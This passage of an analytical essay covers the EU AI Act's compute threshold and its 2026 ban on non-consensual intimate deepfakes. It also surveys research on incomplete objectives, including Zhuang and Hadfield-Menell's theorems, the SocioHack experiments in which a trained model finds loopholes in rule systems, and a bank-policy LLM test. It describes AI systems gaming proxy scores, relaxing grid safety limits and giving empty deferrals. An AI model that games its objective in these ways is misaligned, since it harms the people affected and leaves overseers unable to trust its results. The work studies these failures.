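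This figure is useful because a developer can calculate it in advance. The Act gives developers two weeks to notify the Commission once they know a model will pass the threshold, so regulators can learn about it before anyone has tested the finished model. Larger training runs have also tended to produce more capable models. Under the recitals, the numbered paragraphs in which EU lawmakers give their reasons, later fine-tuning and the generation of artificial training data also count toward the threshold, so a developer can't stay below it just by splitting the work into stages.

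But the threshold measures training computation, and developers keep getting more capability from the same amount. If better methods halve the computing needed for a given level of capability, a model trained with 5 × 10²⁴ operations can do what once took 10²⁵, and the Act no longer presumes that it poses a systemic risk. The threshold also ignores the number of users and the computing a model uses when it answers, although many models do better on hard problems when they work on them for longer. A specialised model can be dangerous in one field after a fairly small training run. Image generators that can undress people in photographs, for example, need far less than 10²⁵ operations.

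The Act gives the Commission two ways to correct the proxy without a new law. It can change the threshold through a delegated act, which takes effect unless Parliament or the Council objects within three months, or six if either asks for more time. The Commission can also designate an individual model below the threshold as posing systemic risk, either on its own initiative or after a warning from a panel of independent scientists. In doing so, it considers criteria such as test results and the number of users. A developer whose model is above the threshold can try to show that the model exceptionally poses no systemic risk.

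These powers make the threshold less rigid than it looks, but they work only if somebody notices that a smaller model is dangerous. They also don't allow new kinds of duties or new bans.

### Fake intimate images in the original design

The 2021 proposal required only disclosure for deepfakes, which are realistic fake images or recordings made by software. Anyone who used AI to make one would have to reveal that it was artificial, so that people could "make informed choices or step back".

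A label protects viewers from being deceived but does much less for a woman whose face is on a fake nude, because the image can humiliate her even when everyone who sees it knows it is fake. Yet the European Commission had listed human dignity, private life, equality between women and men and the rights of the child among the rights its proposal would protect. That suggests an omission, though a list of aims is weak evidence of one.

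Lawmakers gave a different explanation when they added the ban. The recitals of the *Digital Omnibus on AI* (European Parliament and Council of the EU, 2026), which amended the Act, attribute the change to "technological and societal developments" since 2024, including the widespread use of systems that generate this material. The tools had indeed become common, but the technology was older. In 2019, two years before the Commission proposed the Act, an app called DeepNude was generating fake nude images from photographs of women.

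Lawmakers also knew about the problem of sexual deepfakes when they passed the original Act. In May 2024, a month before they signed it, Parliament and the Council adopted a directive on violence against women. The directive requires member states to criminalize producing and publishing sexually explicit deepfakes of people without their consent, where this is likely to cause serious harm. A 2011 directive already covered realistic sexual images of children.

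The gap in the AI Act therefore looks more like a choice of legal instrument than a failure to foresee the harm. Lawmakers used criminal law against people who published the images but did not restrict the tools used to make them. That was partly reasonable, since many of those tools can also make harmless pictures. But the 2024 directive doesn't cover a fake nude of an adult that its maker never publishes, and it does little about companies that sell the tools. Member states also had until June 2027 to put it into national law. The 2026 recitals don't mention an earlier decision to permit the tools, so it is unclear whether lawmakers had rejected a ban or never considered one.

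### From Grok to the ban

Euronews (2026) reported that in early January 2026 Grok, the chatbot built into the social network X, was producing about 6,700 sexualised images an hour, dozens of them involving children. The European Commission opened a formal investigation, and X restricted the images Grok could make of real people.

The EU was already considering a suitable law, the Omnibus, which the Commission had proposed in November 2025 to simplify the AI Act and postpone some of its duties. *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, by the law firm Cuatrecasas, notes that this proposal contained no ban on intimate imagery. In March 2026 the Council added one to its negotiating position, and Parliament added a similar one. The two sides agreed on the Omnibus on 7 May, according to the European Commission's *EU agrees to simplify AI rules to boost innovation* (2026). Parliament then approved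 it by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions, according to its press release *AI Act*. The law entered into force on 27 July, and the ban applied from 2 December.

That is eleven months from the scandal to the ban, compared with fifteen years for easier medicine caps in the United States.

The Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reproduces the enacted wording of the ban, which covers realistic images, videos, audio and similar material that, without an identifiable person's explicit consent, depict their intimate parts or depict them in sexually explicit activity. A separate ban covers child sexual abuse material. A provider breaks either ban if its system is intended to make such material. A provider also breaks it if the material is a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" that users can get without significant technical modification, and the provider lacks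 reasonable and adequate safeguards to prevent it and to correct misuse.

The table applies the wording on intimate imagery, and the recitals that explain it, to some examples involving adults.

| System | Likely result for the provider |
|---|---|
| An app sold for undressing people in photographs without their consent | Banned because of its intended purpose |
| A general chatbot that makes such images on request and has no effective safeguards | Banned because the outcome is foreseeable |
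| A chatbot with up-to-date safeguards, which an expert defeats by substantially modifying the system | Probably allowed |
| A clothes-fitting app that exposes no intimate parts | Allowed |
| A program that brightens an existing intimate photograph | Allowed, because it doesn't increase exposure |

The second situation matters most for Grok. Under the 2021 approach, a company could truthfully say that its chatbot was not intended for making fake nudes. Now it must also consider what people can easily make the chatbot do. Relying on intended purpose had left a gap for general-purpose systems, and lawmakers closed it for this one harm.

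The ban doesn't cover all the kinds of images involved in the scandal that prompted it. The recitals exclude realistic pictures of partly undressed adults if they show no intimate parts or sexual activity. The ban therefore doesn't cover a system that puts a real woman in a bikini without her consent, although that image is sexualised and X's own restrictions covered people in revealing clothes. The hourly figure for Grok doesn't separate nudity from the rest, so we can't use it to estimate how many images the ban would have stopped.

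The new provisions also ban using a system to make this material, but this ban applies only to a "deployer", which the Act defines to exclude people acting in a personal, non-professional capacity. It therefore doesn't cover a teenager who makes a fake nude of a classmate at home. The provisions should make the app harder to find, but punishing the teenager is still a matter for criminal law.

### The drafting and the first day of enforcement

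Some governments worried that closing this gap would create new ones. In comments the Council of the EU (2026) collected in February, Ireland supported the ban but asked for careful drafting to avoid "unintended consequences". A complete ban could have made some safety testing illegal, because testers have to try to make a system produce child sexual abuse material to check that it refuses. Lawmakers allowed for this with an exception for cases where national law provides a defence, and the recitals give safety testing as an example. The defences available to testers may still differ between countries.

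The required safeguards are less clearly defined. The recitals mention measures such as cleaning the training data, training the model to refuse, filtering its output and detecting abuse, which are adequate if they match the state of the art and "sufficiently reduce" the likelihood of such material. A provider can calculate whether its model's training passed 10²⁵ operations, because that threshold is a precise rule, but it must judge whether its safeguards meet the broader standard. The judgement is hardest for open-source models, because the provider can't control downloaded copies. The recitals take into account how a provider releases a model, but don't specify how much this lowers the standard.

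The Commission published draft guidelines on the bans when they took effect and invited comments until 8 January 2027, according to The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026). Providers already faced fines of up to €35 million or, for companies, up to 7 per cent of worldwide turnover. The provider of a general image generator has more reason to complain about facing fines before the guidelines are final than a company selling a "nudification" (undressing) app, which hardly needs guidelines to know that the ban applies to it.

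On the same day, the Commission used the Digital Services Act, a separate law on online platforms, to ask Google Play, Apple's App Store, Google Search and Meta what they were doing to keep nudification apps off their services. App stores and search engines mostly distribute or advertise tools that other companies make, so the ban on providers doesn't apply to them in that role. The requests are a first step and don't establish that Google, Apple or Meta broke the law.

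Mediafax's *UE interzice aplicațiile de „nudificare” cu inteligență artificială* (2026, in Romanian) reported that Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, said that removing images after the harm was done, or disclosing their origin, was nowhere near enough. The Commission had proposed disclosure as the remedy in 2021.

### Adding to the list

A law built on lists will need additions. The European Commission called its proposal "future-proof", but it limited the high-risk list to systems whose risks had already materialised or were likely to do so soon. This kept speculative dangers out of the law and made it fairly clear to companies which uses were forbidden. On this view, such a law is working as intended when legislators add a ban after a new abuse becomes common.

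The ban came too late for people harmed before it was added. Lawmakers also needed a suitable bill to add it to, and without the Omnibus the ban would probably have taken longer. They might have left a less visible abuse out of the bill.

EDRi, a network of digital rights groups, argues in its *AI Omnibus analysis* (2026) that lawmakers rushed the bans and added them through the wrong process, because the Act already provides for a regular review of its prohibited uses. That review might have produced better wording and considered other harms too. But it would almost certainly have been slower, because it ends in a report by the Commission and lawmakers would still have had to pass an amendment.

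Opening a law to add one protection also lets negotiators bargain over the rest. The Omnibus postponed the duties for high-risk AI in products such as medical devices by a year, to August 2028. It also weakened companies' duty to make sure their staff understood AI, so that they now only have to take measures that support such learning. The European Parliament and Council of the EU justified the changes partly by delays in writing technical standards, which had made compliance harder than expected. Companies that had prepared for the original dates had to revise their plans, and the people the postponed duties would protect must wait longer. These drawbacks come from the Omnibus as a whole, however, and the Commission had proposed a postponement before the ban was added.

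A faster method would be to let the Commission extend the list of bans by delegated act, as it can already change the computing threshold, but the EU treaties allow delegated acts only for "non-essential" parts of a law. Adjusting a number fits that description much better than banning a product, because a ban restricts what companies may sell and, for images, what people may express.

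## Why harder optimisation makes an omitted goal cost more

Legislators can add missing goals to a law one at a time, as the EU did with intimate imagery, but each gap can do harm until they close it. The amount of harm depends partly on how hard firms or programs pursue what the law rewards. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2020) models this mathematically. The paper is about AI systems, but its model fits anyone pursuing a score that omits part of what the person who set it wants.

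### A score that covers only some of the goals

In the model, a *principal*, such as a regulator, cares about *L* attributes of the world. A state *s* lists the level of each attribute, and its total value to the principal, *U*(*s*), rises with every attribute. Resources are limited, so only states with *C*(*s*) ≤ 0 are possible, and the cost function *C* also rises with every attribute. No attribute *i* can fall below its floor, *b*ᵢ.

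The principal relies on an *agent* to change the world, and gives it a score based on only *J* attributes, where *J* is smaller than *L*. The agent changes the world gradually, within the resource limit, and eventually gets as close as it can to the highest possible score. The unscored attributes do not affect the score, so the agent gains nothing by protecting them.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell illustrate this with a system that recommends content to users. Its designers care about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being, but they score only the first two, which are easier to measure. Total value is the sum of the four attributes, and their squares can sum to at most 100. The table shows one possible path, assuming that no attribute can fall below zero.

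| Revenue, engagement, diversity, well-being | Score | Total value | Unscored value lost per extra point of score, at that stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3, 3, 5, 5 | 6 | 16 | 0 |
| 5, 5, 5, 5 | 10 | 20 | 1 |
| 6, 6, 3.74, 3.74 | 12 | 19.5 | 1.6 |
| 7, 7, 1, 1 | 14 | 16 | 7 |
| 7.07, 7.07, 0, 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 | no higher score possible |

The system starts with resources to spare, since the squares sum to only 68, and it can raise revenue and engagement without reducing diversity or well-being. At 5, 5, 5, 5 the squares reach the limit of 100. After that, any gain in score reduces diversity or well-being, and the loss per point gained keeps growing. Gaining the last 0.14 points of score lowers the unscored value by two points.

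An agent that stopped at a score of 10 would have given the designers the best state available. The omission had done no harm at that point, but by the end it has lowered total value by almost six points. The score rises throughout, so a designer who watched only the score would not see that total value had peaked.

### The two theorems

Theorem 1 describes where the agent ends up. If the state settles at some point *s*\*, then

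*s*\*ₖ = *b*ₖ for every unscored attribute *k*.

The agent reduces every attribute outside the score to its lowest possible value. This result requires the score and the cost function to be continuous and to increase with each attribute they cover. Suppose the agent stopped while diversity, which the score omits, was still above its minimum. It could lower diversity slightly and use the freed resources to raise revenue, which the score includes. The new state would be possible and would score higher, so the agent would not have finished optimising.

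Theorem 1 does not establish that the final state is bad. Theorem 2 gives conditions under which it can be as bad as anyone cares to name. The set of states

{*s* : *C*(*s*) ≤ 0 and *U*(*s*) ≥ *u*}

is compact for every number *u* if and only if the following holds: for every *u*, every score that leaves out at least one attribute, and every unscored attribute *k*, there is a level *B* such that total value ends at or below *u* whenever *b*ₖ is lower than *B*.

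A compact set is closed and bounded. Roughly, the condition means that anyone who keeps changing the world in one direction will eventually run out of resources or push total value below *u*. This is often plausible, because each extra unit of something usually benefits people less and takes more resources than the last.

The theorem also requires a low enough floor. In the recommendation example the floor is zero, so optimising this score can't push total value below 14.1. Neth's *Against Proxy Optimization* uses a simpler case with two attributes, *x* and *y*, where total value is *x* + *y*, the score is *x*, and the resource limit is 2ˣ + 2ʸ ≤ 20. With a floor of zero, the agent finishes at about (4.25, 0). If the floor for *y* were −10, it would finish at about (4.32, −10), gaining 0.07 points of *x* but losing ten points of *y*, and total value would be −5.7.

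Neth doubts that Theorem 2 explains why incomplete scores do harm, because the theorem shows only what would happen if the floors were low. With a floor of zero, a principal who starts at (2, 2) ends up slightly better off, while one who starts at (3, 3) ends up worse off. The compactness condition also excludes any case where there is a limit to how bad things can get, even though an incomplete score can do harm there too.

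Neth prefers to assume that in every best possible state, at least one unscored attribute is above its minimum. Under Theorem 1, all unscored attributes end at their minimum, so the agent can't finish in a best state. This conclusion is weaker but suits regulation better, because a rule that misses the best outcome may still be much better than no rule. For example, the airbags that carmakers built for the original crash test saved far more people than they killed.

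Some omissions do no harm. If every unit of *x* the agent gives up yields a unit of *y*, and *y* is always worth twice as much as *x*, then maximising a score based only on *y* leads to the best state. A regulator could safely ignore other goals if the stated objective outweighed them at every level, but few objectives do.

### Two remedies and what they assume

One remedy is to make the agent keep every unscored attribute at its starting value. Any gain in the score is then an equal gain in total value, provided the score gives the right weight to each attribute it covers. From 3, 3, 5, 5 the recommendation system would stop at 5, 5, 5, 5, which is ideal. From 3, 3, 1, 1 it would stop at 7, 7, 1, 1, with a total of 16 instead of 20, because diversity and well-being would stay at their poor starting levels.

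This assumes that the agent can keep many unlisted things unchanged, which Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell accept is difficult. A regulator could require new products to be no worse than old ones in any respect, but someone would still have to decide which respects to check.

The other remedy is for the principal to update the score regularly, or switch the agent off. If the agent might destroy much unscored value for a tiny gain in the score, the only safe choice is to switch it off immediately. The model therefore requires an *efficient* agent, which lowers unscored attributes only as far as it must to raise the score.

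With such an agent, the principal should score the attributes that currently matter most relative to the resources they use. The measure of this is an attribute's *sensitivity*:

(∂*U*/∂*s*ᵢ) ÷ (∂*C*/∂*s*ᵢ)

In the recommendation example, each attribute's sensitivity equals 1/(2*s*ᵢ). At the start it is 1/6 for revenue and engagement and 1/10 for diversity and well-being, so the principal is right to score the first two. When all four attributes reach 5, their sensitivities are equal and the principal should stop. If the system had already gone on to 6, 6, 3.74, 3.74, the principal would switch the score to diversity and well-being.

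For this to work, the principal must be able to see every attribute, including the unscored ones, and know how much each matters. Updating therefore helps when regulators remember a goal but can't put it into the score, and does little when nobody is watching the goal. The agent must also change the world slowly compared with the time between updates, and must not interfere with the updates. US regulators took 24 years to replace the adult test for most medicine caps, so a fast agent would have had plenty of time to do harm.

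Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also combine the remedies. If the principal keeps updating the score to cover the most and least sensitive attributes, and the agent holds the others steady, the process reaches the best possible state. This result depends on the assumptions behind both remedies.

### Paying for one task among several

Economists had studied a similar problem among employees. In Holmström and Milgrom's *Multitask Principal–Agent Analyses* (1991), a worker has several tasks, some harder to measure than others. If the employer pays for results on the easier-to-measure tasks, the worker moves effort to them from the rest. This can explain why employers pay fixed wages even when they have good measures of output and workers respond strongly to incentives.

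A regulator can make the overall result worse by attaching a larger reward or penalty to the measured goal. A weaker incentive may be better if the regulated party would otherwise do a reasonable job of everything. This works for a conscientious employee on a fixed wage, but not for a program that only raises its score, because nothing else directs the program toward the goals that the score omits.

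Holmström and Milgrom, and later economists, also studied how effort on one task makes another harder or easier, as *Power and Limitations of Aggregation in Compound AI Systems* (2026) explains. Tasks are *substitutes* if effort on one makes further effort on the other harder, and *complements* if it makes it easier. An incentive for one of two complements can improve both. In his Nobel lecture, *Pay For Performance and Beyond* (2016), Holmström described how his work had moved from pay for performance to the many non-financial ways firms direct their employees.

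### Theory from 2025 and 2026

*Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026) shows that adding every missing goal to a score isn't enough if the score has the wrong trade-offs. Suppose the recommendation system's score covers all four attributes but counts revenue and engagement ten times as heavily as diversity and well-being. The system finishes with revenue and engagement at about 7.04 each and diversity and well-being at about 0.70 each. The total value is 15.5, less than the 16 it started with. With a weighting of two to one, the total would be 19.

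Cross and colleagues prove a general result about states in which nobody can improve one attribute without reducing another. If the possible states are bounded, then for any such state there is a score that rises with every attribute and still leads the agent there. In one of their examples, a restaurant program's score rewards both meals served and customer satisfaction, but the program sacrifices satisfaction entirely. They acknowledge that proving such bad scores exist doesn't show how likely anyone is to choose one.

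*Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) shows that even a small reward for the wrong thing can matter. An employment service might receive a small payment for each month a person spends in training and a large one for placing that person in a job, after which the payments stop. If the training payments can continue indefinitely, the service may earn most by never placing anyone.

*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) considers how much a designer would have to specify to make a fixed objective safe for a very capable agent. Its example is a program that manages an electricity grid and scores better when there are fewer outages. Many outages are protective shutdowns, so the program relaxes the safety limits that trigger them, which risks a much larger blackout. The designer could forbid this after noticing it, but there are too many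 possible failures to rule out in advance.

According to their main theorem, the amount of information needed is prohibitive. The theorem assumes that knowing whether one outcome is good reveals nothing about any other, which is rarely true. They extend it to groups of similar outcomes that are all equally good or bad. They leave to future work more realistic kinds of generalisation and the question of when updating the objective would prevent disaster.

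They also prove that, under a mild condition, even a poor proxy can improve on the starting point if the agent optimises it only gently, a result they call "Goldilocks' Law". This matches the recommendation example, where total value rises until the score reaches 10. Maier, Maier and David (2025), in *Take Goodhart Seriously*, argue that nobody can locate the turning point in advance, and conclude that developers of general-purpose AI need a limit on optimisation. But a limit set without knowing the turning point could be too loose or needlessly strict.

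*Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* (Wang and Huang, 2026) applies Holmström and Milgrom's approach to AI agents that use tools. An evaluator has to check each tool and also how the tools work together. If every pair interacts, ten tools give at least 55 things to check and twenty give at least 210. An evaluator who can check five things per tool would cover at most 91 per cent of them with ten tools and 48 per cent with twenty. Coverage keeps falling only if evaluation budgets grow more slowly than the square of the number of tools, and some of the unchecked interactions may not matter much.

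*Alignment via Generalization* (2026) argues that more capable models can exploit subtler gaps in a proxy without any deliberate deception. An agent may do the same damage as a regulated firm that games a rule, without knowing that it is defeating anyone's purpose.

### How well the model fits real rules

The agent in the model always gains from a higher score, but most firms only need to pass. A manufacturer whose cap keeps out enough children to pass gains nothing under the rule by keeping out more. Its objective is profit, and it must pass the test to sell the product.

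The reasoning behind Theorem 1 still applies, with profit as the score. A firm that optimises harder finds cheaper ways to pass the test, and cuts any spending that neither the test nor its customers reward. For example, the pyjama makers reportedly saved money by not washing out surface Tris.

Medicine caps violate the assumption that goals compete, because an easy-to-use cap also protects children when adults are more likely to put it back on. If regulators could have scored manufacturers on how many children got into medicines at home, making a cap harder for adults to use could have worsened the score. The proof of Theorem 1 would then fail, because giving up ease of use would no longer help the manufacturer. Ease of use and child safety partly supported each other, but the old test could not show this because testers tried packages on children and adults separately and did not measure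 how often people left caps off at home.

Airbags fit the model better, because a bag that inflates harder can do more for an unbelted man in a fast crash but is more dangerous to a child against the dashboard. But the early bags were harsher than the original test required, so their makers were not efficient agents in the model's sense. With harder optimisation, they might have found a gentler bag that also passed. Regulators came closer to a real conflict between protecting the man and protecting the child in 2000, when they had to choose between test speeds of 25 and 30 mph.

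Fuel economy standards fit the model best. The single average rewarded manufacturers for making cars smaller and lighter but didn't account for the protection occupants lost, and a stricter standard increased the pressure to do so. NHTSA later based targets on footprint, the area between a car's wheels. This revised what the standard rewarded, much like the updates proposed in the model, although it gave manufacturers some reason to enlarge cars.

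### What restrains firms and may not restrain software

Firms also have reasons to care about things a test leaves out. An injured customer may be able to sue even if the product passed it, and bad publicity can hurt sales. Redesigning a product costs money, so engineers often stop at the first design that is good enough. Carmakers kept their airbags stronger than the easier sled test required, and clothing manufacturers withdrew chlorinated Tris voluntarily.

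These restraints vary in strength. A lawsuit is a weak threat when a chemical might cause cancer decades later and nobody can trace a particular cancer to a pair of pyjamas. The cost of redesign can also discourage manufacturers from serving a goal the rule omits, as it may have done with the early airbags.

Wang and Huang use λ, a number between 0 and 1, to measure how far an agent's behaviour follows the score instead of the principal's full aims. The agent gives an unscored goal only 1 − λ of its true weight. The table assumes two equally important goals, only one of which is scored, at its true weight. The quality achieved on each goal is the square root of the effort spent on it. Ideally, each goal would get half the effort.

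| λ | Share of effort on the unscored goal |
|---|---|
| 0.2 | 39% |
| 0.5 | 20% |
| 0.9 | 1% |

Liability and reputation lower λ for a firm, because they make it behave as though it cared about some of the omitted goals. If the firm uses software to do the search and gives it only the score, λ moves towards 1. The firm can still be sued, but that threat affects the design only if someone includes it in the software's objective or checks the result before using it. Software that has learned something about what people want may have a lower λ, even if nobody wrote those goals down.

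Software can also greatly reduce the work of trying another design. An engineering team might stop at a score of 10 because the next improvement isn't worth a month's work, while a program can keep going to 14.1, and the last gains do the most damage. The program may get there before a regulator has collected a year of injury data, so updating the rule works only if regulators monitor injuries more closely or the firm slows the program down.

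Some software only applies a rule. The UK's liver score, for example, ranks patients who are already waiting and doesn't search for ways to change them, so it can't push unscored attributes to their minimum. But it repeats the same omission in every ranking. The model's pressure on unscored attributes returns when the people or firms being ranked use their own software to raise their scores.

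## Experiments with software and language models given written rules

Software that *applies* a rule, such as the liver score, computes a result from the facts of a case. Somebody must first *interpret* the rule by deciding what its words require where they are unclear. Other people or programs may then *optimise* against the rule by searching for whatever scores best under it. An omitted goal causes different problems in each task. Researchers have studied these tasks with student programmers and, more recently, with language models.

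### Turning a speed limit into code

A speed limit looks like the easiest kind of rule to automate, because the program only has to compare two numbers. Lisa Shay, Woodrow Hartzog, John Nelson and Gregory Conti tested this in *Do Robots Dream of Electric Laws?*, presented in 2013. According to *Strict-ish liability?*, a post on the Uehiro Centre's ethics blog at Oxford, a sensor recorded a car's speed over an hour-long commute, and 52 programmers, working separately, each wrote a program to count the violations and issue mock tickets. The programmers were third-year computer science students at West Point, the US military academy, as Ars Technica's *Four academics conduct an "experiment in the law as algorithm"* (2013) reports. They also had a file of speed limits for the route, and two weeks to finish.

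The researchers told one group of programmers to implement "the letter of the law". Other programmers worked from a detailed written specification that a computer scientist and a lawyer had checked. Robohub's *We Robot Conference* (2013), which reports on the researchers' talk, describes the main choice as between following the letter of the law, by ticketing every violation, and following its intent, by tolerating minor ones.

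The 52 programs issued anywhere from no tickets to one for every sensor reading above the limit. Students who followed the letter of the law found that their programs issued far more tickets than a police officer would. Because the range covers all the programs, it doesn't show how much the specification increased agreement among those who used it.

A hypothetical drive shows how competent programmers can reach such different results. The car records its speed once a second. The driver spends four minutes at 2 mph over the limit and 20 seconds at 12 mph over. The car also drifts 1 mph over the limit six times on hills, for five seconds each time.

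| How the program counts | Tickets |
|---|---|
| One for each reading above the limit | 290 |
| One for each unbroken stretch above the limit | 8 |
| One for each stretch more than 10 mph above the limit | 1 |
| The same, but only if the stretch lasts 30 seconds | 0 |

All four programs compare the speeds and limits correctly. They differ in what they count as one offence and how much speeding they ignore, and the posted limit specifies neither. At $100 a ticket, fines for the same drive would range from $0 to $29,000.

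### What police officers had been adding

Lawmakers could leave these questions open because officers answered them on the road. According to Ars Technica, most officers allow 5 to 10 mph over the limit before they consider a ticket. Officers can let someone off for a good reason, and they can make allowances for what a driver can't control, such as the hills that pushed the car in the experiment over the limit even though the driver had set the cruise control to it. They have too little time to chase trivial offences. An officer with a speed gun can't follow a car continuously, so no one has to decide whether to charge a driver hundreds of times for one trip.

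In *Inefficiently Automated Law Enforcement*, the same four researchers (Hartzog, Conti and colleagues, 2015) later argued that lawmakers wrote such laws with "implicit assumptions of leniency and discretion". They want agencies that automate one stage of enforcement, such as detection, to preserve human judgement at another.

Leniency counts as an omitted goal only if lawmakers wanted it. This is plausible, since a legislature that expected the police to catch every violation would probably have chosen different limits or smaller fines. But the experiment tested programmers, so it isn't evidence of what legislators intended. Discretion also lets officers excuse their friends for bad reasons, and people at the 2013 talk asked whether human bias and corruption were better than inflexible software.

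The programmers saw that something was missing. When asked whether they would want to drive on roads policed by their own programs, all but one said no. The remaining programmer wanted a secret exemption for herself.

Programmers already make choices like these in real systems. Harry Surden, who moderated the talk, pointed out that tax-preparation software contains many judgements about what the law means, which the US tax authority accepts largely without question. Publishing the code would help outsiders find those judgements but might not explain them. *Specification languages for computational laws versus basic legal principles* (2025) points out that a description of how a program works does not reveal why the programmer read the law that way.

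*Inside Baseball* (2026) finds a deliberate gap between a clear written rule and what baseball's automated ball-strike system enforces. By contrast, a programmer whose software would ticket a driver 290 times may hardly have noticed making the choice that led to those tickets.

### A language model that interprets a bank's policy

A language model can read a policy directly, so nobody has to translate it into code, but it interprets the policy afresh in every case. In *Mechanical Enforcement for LLM Governance*, de la Chica Rodríguez and Martí-González (2026), of the bank Santander's AI laboratory, tested this with Llama 3.1 70B, which Meta released in 2024. They gave the model a written policy and 300 invented banking cases. Each case included a risk score, an amount of money, a measure of how complete the file was, and any of five warning flags, such as one for money laundering. The model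 had to approve, approve conditionally, escalate, defer or decline each case, and explain why.

A deferral is useful only if it tells the human reviewer what is missing and why that matters. In 27 per cent of the model's deferrals, the explanation named too few details of the case or did not say why they prevented a decision. This figure is rough because the model deferred few cases. A typical inadequate explanation is that the situation is complex and needs further review, which satisfies a policy that requires a reason but gives the reviewer no useful information.

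The researchers then presented each case again with the fields in reverse order and the risks described in softer language. The model changed its decision in a third of the cases. The researchers had set the model to give the same answer to the same input, so random variation between runs can't explain the changes. Softer language might reasonably make a reader less worried, but the order of the fields should make no difference. The test doesn't separate the two effects.

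In a second setup, fixed rules outside the model decided about a third of the cases. For example, software escalated any transaction above $1 million with a risk score above 0.7. Other software listed the possible decisions and checked the length and vocabulary of the model's explanations.

| | Written policy only | With fixed rules and checks |
|---|---|---|
| Empty deferrals | 27% | 7% |
| Decisions changed by reframing | 33% | 26% |
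| Correct decisions | 42% | 91% |
| Correct decisions when files lacked information | 33% | 39% |

The overall share of empty deferrals fell in the second setup because the fixed rules produced deferrals from a template, which the researchers' scoring counted as perfect. The model did not get better at explaining itself, and about 41 per cent of the deferrals it wrote in that setup were empty.

De la Chica Rodríguez and Martí-González attribute the improvement to taking clear-cut decisions away from the model, but that can't explain all of the 49-percentage-point rise in accuracy. Even if the model had previously got every one of those cases wrong, correcting them would add only 33 points, so some of the other software must have helped. The comparison also favours the fixed rules, because the researchers decided which answers were correct using a rule-based score that relied on the same risk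 score as the fixed rules.

The last row of the table shows that when the researchers removed information from the files, the second setup was right only 39 per cent of the time, yet its deferrals scored higher for information than before. A decision can be wrong even when its explanation cites the exact threshold and the missing document. An auditor who relied on the explanation score, which is itself a proxy, would have seen an improvement.

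This experiment shows that one model can reach different conclusions about the same facts. It tested only one model on one policy, so it can't show how often different models' conclusions would differ.

### A model rewarded for its score

The bank's model had no incentive to prefer one decision over another. In *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society*, Liu, Mou and colleagues (2026) studied a model with such an incentive, using reinforcement learning. In this method, a program tries many actions, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. A formula called the reward function computes the score.

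Their test, SocioHack, contains 72 simulated rule systems. The team built 32 from real rules, including ones on share trading by company insiders, drug patents and airline tickets. They removed amendments that later closed loopholes in these rules. Another 20 are invented institutions with a planted loophole, and the last 20 retell those in fictional worlds, such as a magical academy.

The model being trained, Qwen3-30B, reads the rule, its own role and how it can earn points, then writes a plan in ordinary language. A second model, Gemini 3 Flash, matches the plan to a list of actions, works out their effects from written instructions and calculates the score. Qwen3-30B can't see that list or those instructions, and its prompt contains no instruction to look for loopholes. It writes six plans in each of ten rounds. After each round, software turns any successful exploit into a rule, called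 a patch, and adds it to the prompt. A plan that breaks a patch earns no points.

The table gives the share of amendments, or of the planted loopholes' known fixes, that each method recovered with 60 plans per rule system.

| Method | Real rules | Planted loopholes | Fictional worlds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sampling 60 plans without feedback | 53.75% | 44.15% | 60.60% |
| Prompting again after each patch | 42.81% | 46.46% | 50.92% |
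| Combining and altering the best plans | 53.44% | 52.39% | 59.49% |
| Reinforcement learning | 61.25% | 51.95% | 52.10% |

With the real rules, training the model improved results by only 7.5 percentage points over asking the untrained model 60 times, so most of the ability was there before training. With the fictional worlds, repeated sampling did better than training.

Liu and colleagues ran the same training on four other models, which recovered between 46 and 52 per cent of the real amendments. Without results for the untrained versions, those figures can't show how much the training contributed.

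When the team multiplied the penalties in the score by up to 20, the model took longer to find its first loophole but recovered about as many amendments. This fits the theory of incomplete objectives, since larger penalties protect only what the score already covers.

### How the team counted a match

An amendment counted as recovered if at least one plan exploited the weakness that the amendment had closed. Gemini 3 Flash made this judgement too. To check its judgements, two people independently reviewed 100 pairs of plans and amendments, and a third settled their disagreements. The model's judgement matched theirs in 93 pairs.

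Three of the seven errors were false matches, in which the model counted a plan that did what the amendment would later require, such as removing pre-ticked consent boxes. In the other four, the model missed a real match. One matching plan is enough to count an amendment, so a single false match can add an amendment to the total.

Judging the purpose of a rule is hard for people as well as models. The two reviewers had the amendment in front of them, but before the third stepped in, they disagreed on 17 of the 100 pairs about whether a plan exploited the weakness the amendment was meant to close.

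A broad plan can also match many later amendments. One plan for finding cheap flights matched nine of ten because it combined several tactics in a paragraph. Some of its advice, such as booking well in advance, is common sense.

The figure of 61.25 per cent refers to later amendments, but some amendments reflect a change of priorities or protect a particular business rather than add an omitted goal. About 13 per cent of the trained model's distinct plans for the real rules matched no amendment. Those plans could be unnoticed loopholes or just bad plans.

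### Whether the model already knew the history

The real loopholes and their fixes were public, so the model may have read about them before the experiment. In the drug-patent simulation, the loopholes it found led to patches in the same order as the real reforms of 2003 and 2013, followed by changes that Congress has considered but not passed. Liu and colleagues present this as a sign that the search can retrace regulatory history, though they call the order only a tendency. But a model that remembered the history might well produce the same sequence.

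Training beat every other method only on the real rules, where memory could help. Liu and colleagues instead explain the result by the number of weaknesses in the rules. They say real rules have several, so it is useful to keep searching after a patch closes the first, whereas the planted loopholes are concentrated in one place. The scores in the table don't settle which explanation is right.

Other results are harder to attribute to memory. Nobody had published amendments for the fictional worlds, yet every method recovered at least half of the known fixes. A model trained only on the real rules also scored over 15 percentage points higher on the planted and fictional sets than models trained on those sets. This suggests that it learned something general about finding gaps, although the comparison uses the best of several saved versions of the model. A cleaner test would use rules that regulators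 amended after the developers collected the model's training text.

The simulation has weaknesses too. Reviewers accepted 90 per cent of Gemini's readings of what a plan involved, and 86 per cent of those in which Gemini had recorded any action. The trained model might also have learned to exploit quirks in how Gemini reads plans instead of the rules. To test this, the team showed it pairs of plans and asked which would score higher. It was right 53.7 per cent of the time, barely better than chance. This result is only modestly reassuring, because training can push a model towards whatever the scorer rewards without teaching it to predict the scores.

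Liu and colleagues treat their results as evidence of how such exploitation could arise, and don't claim to measure damage in the real world.

### What patching did

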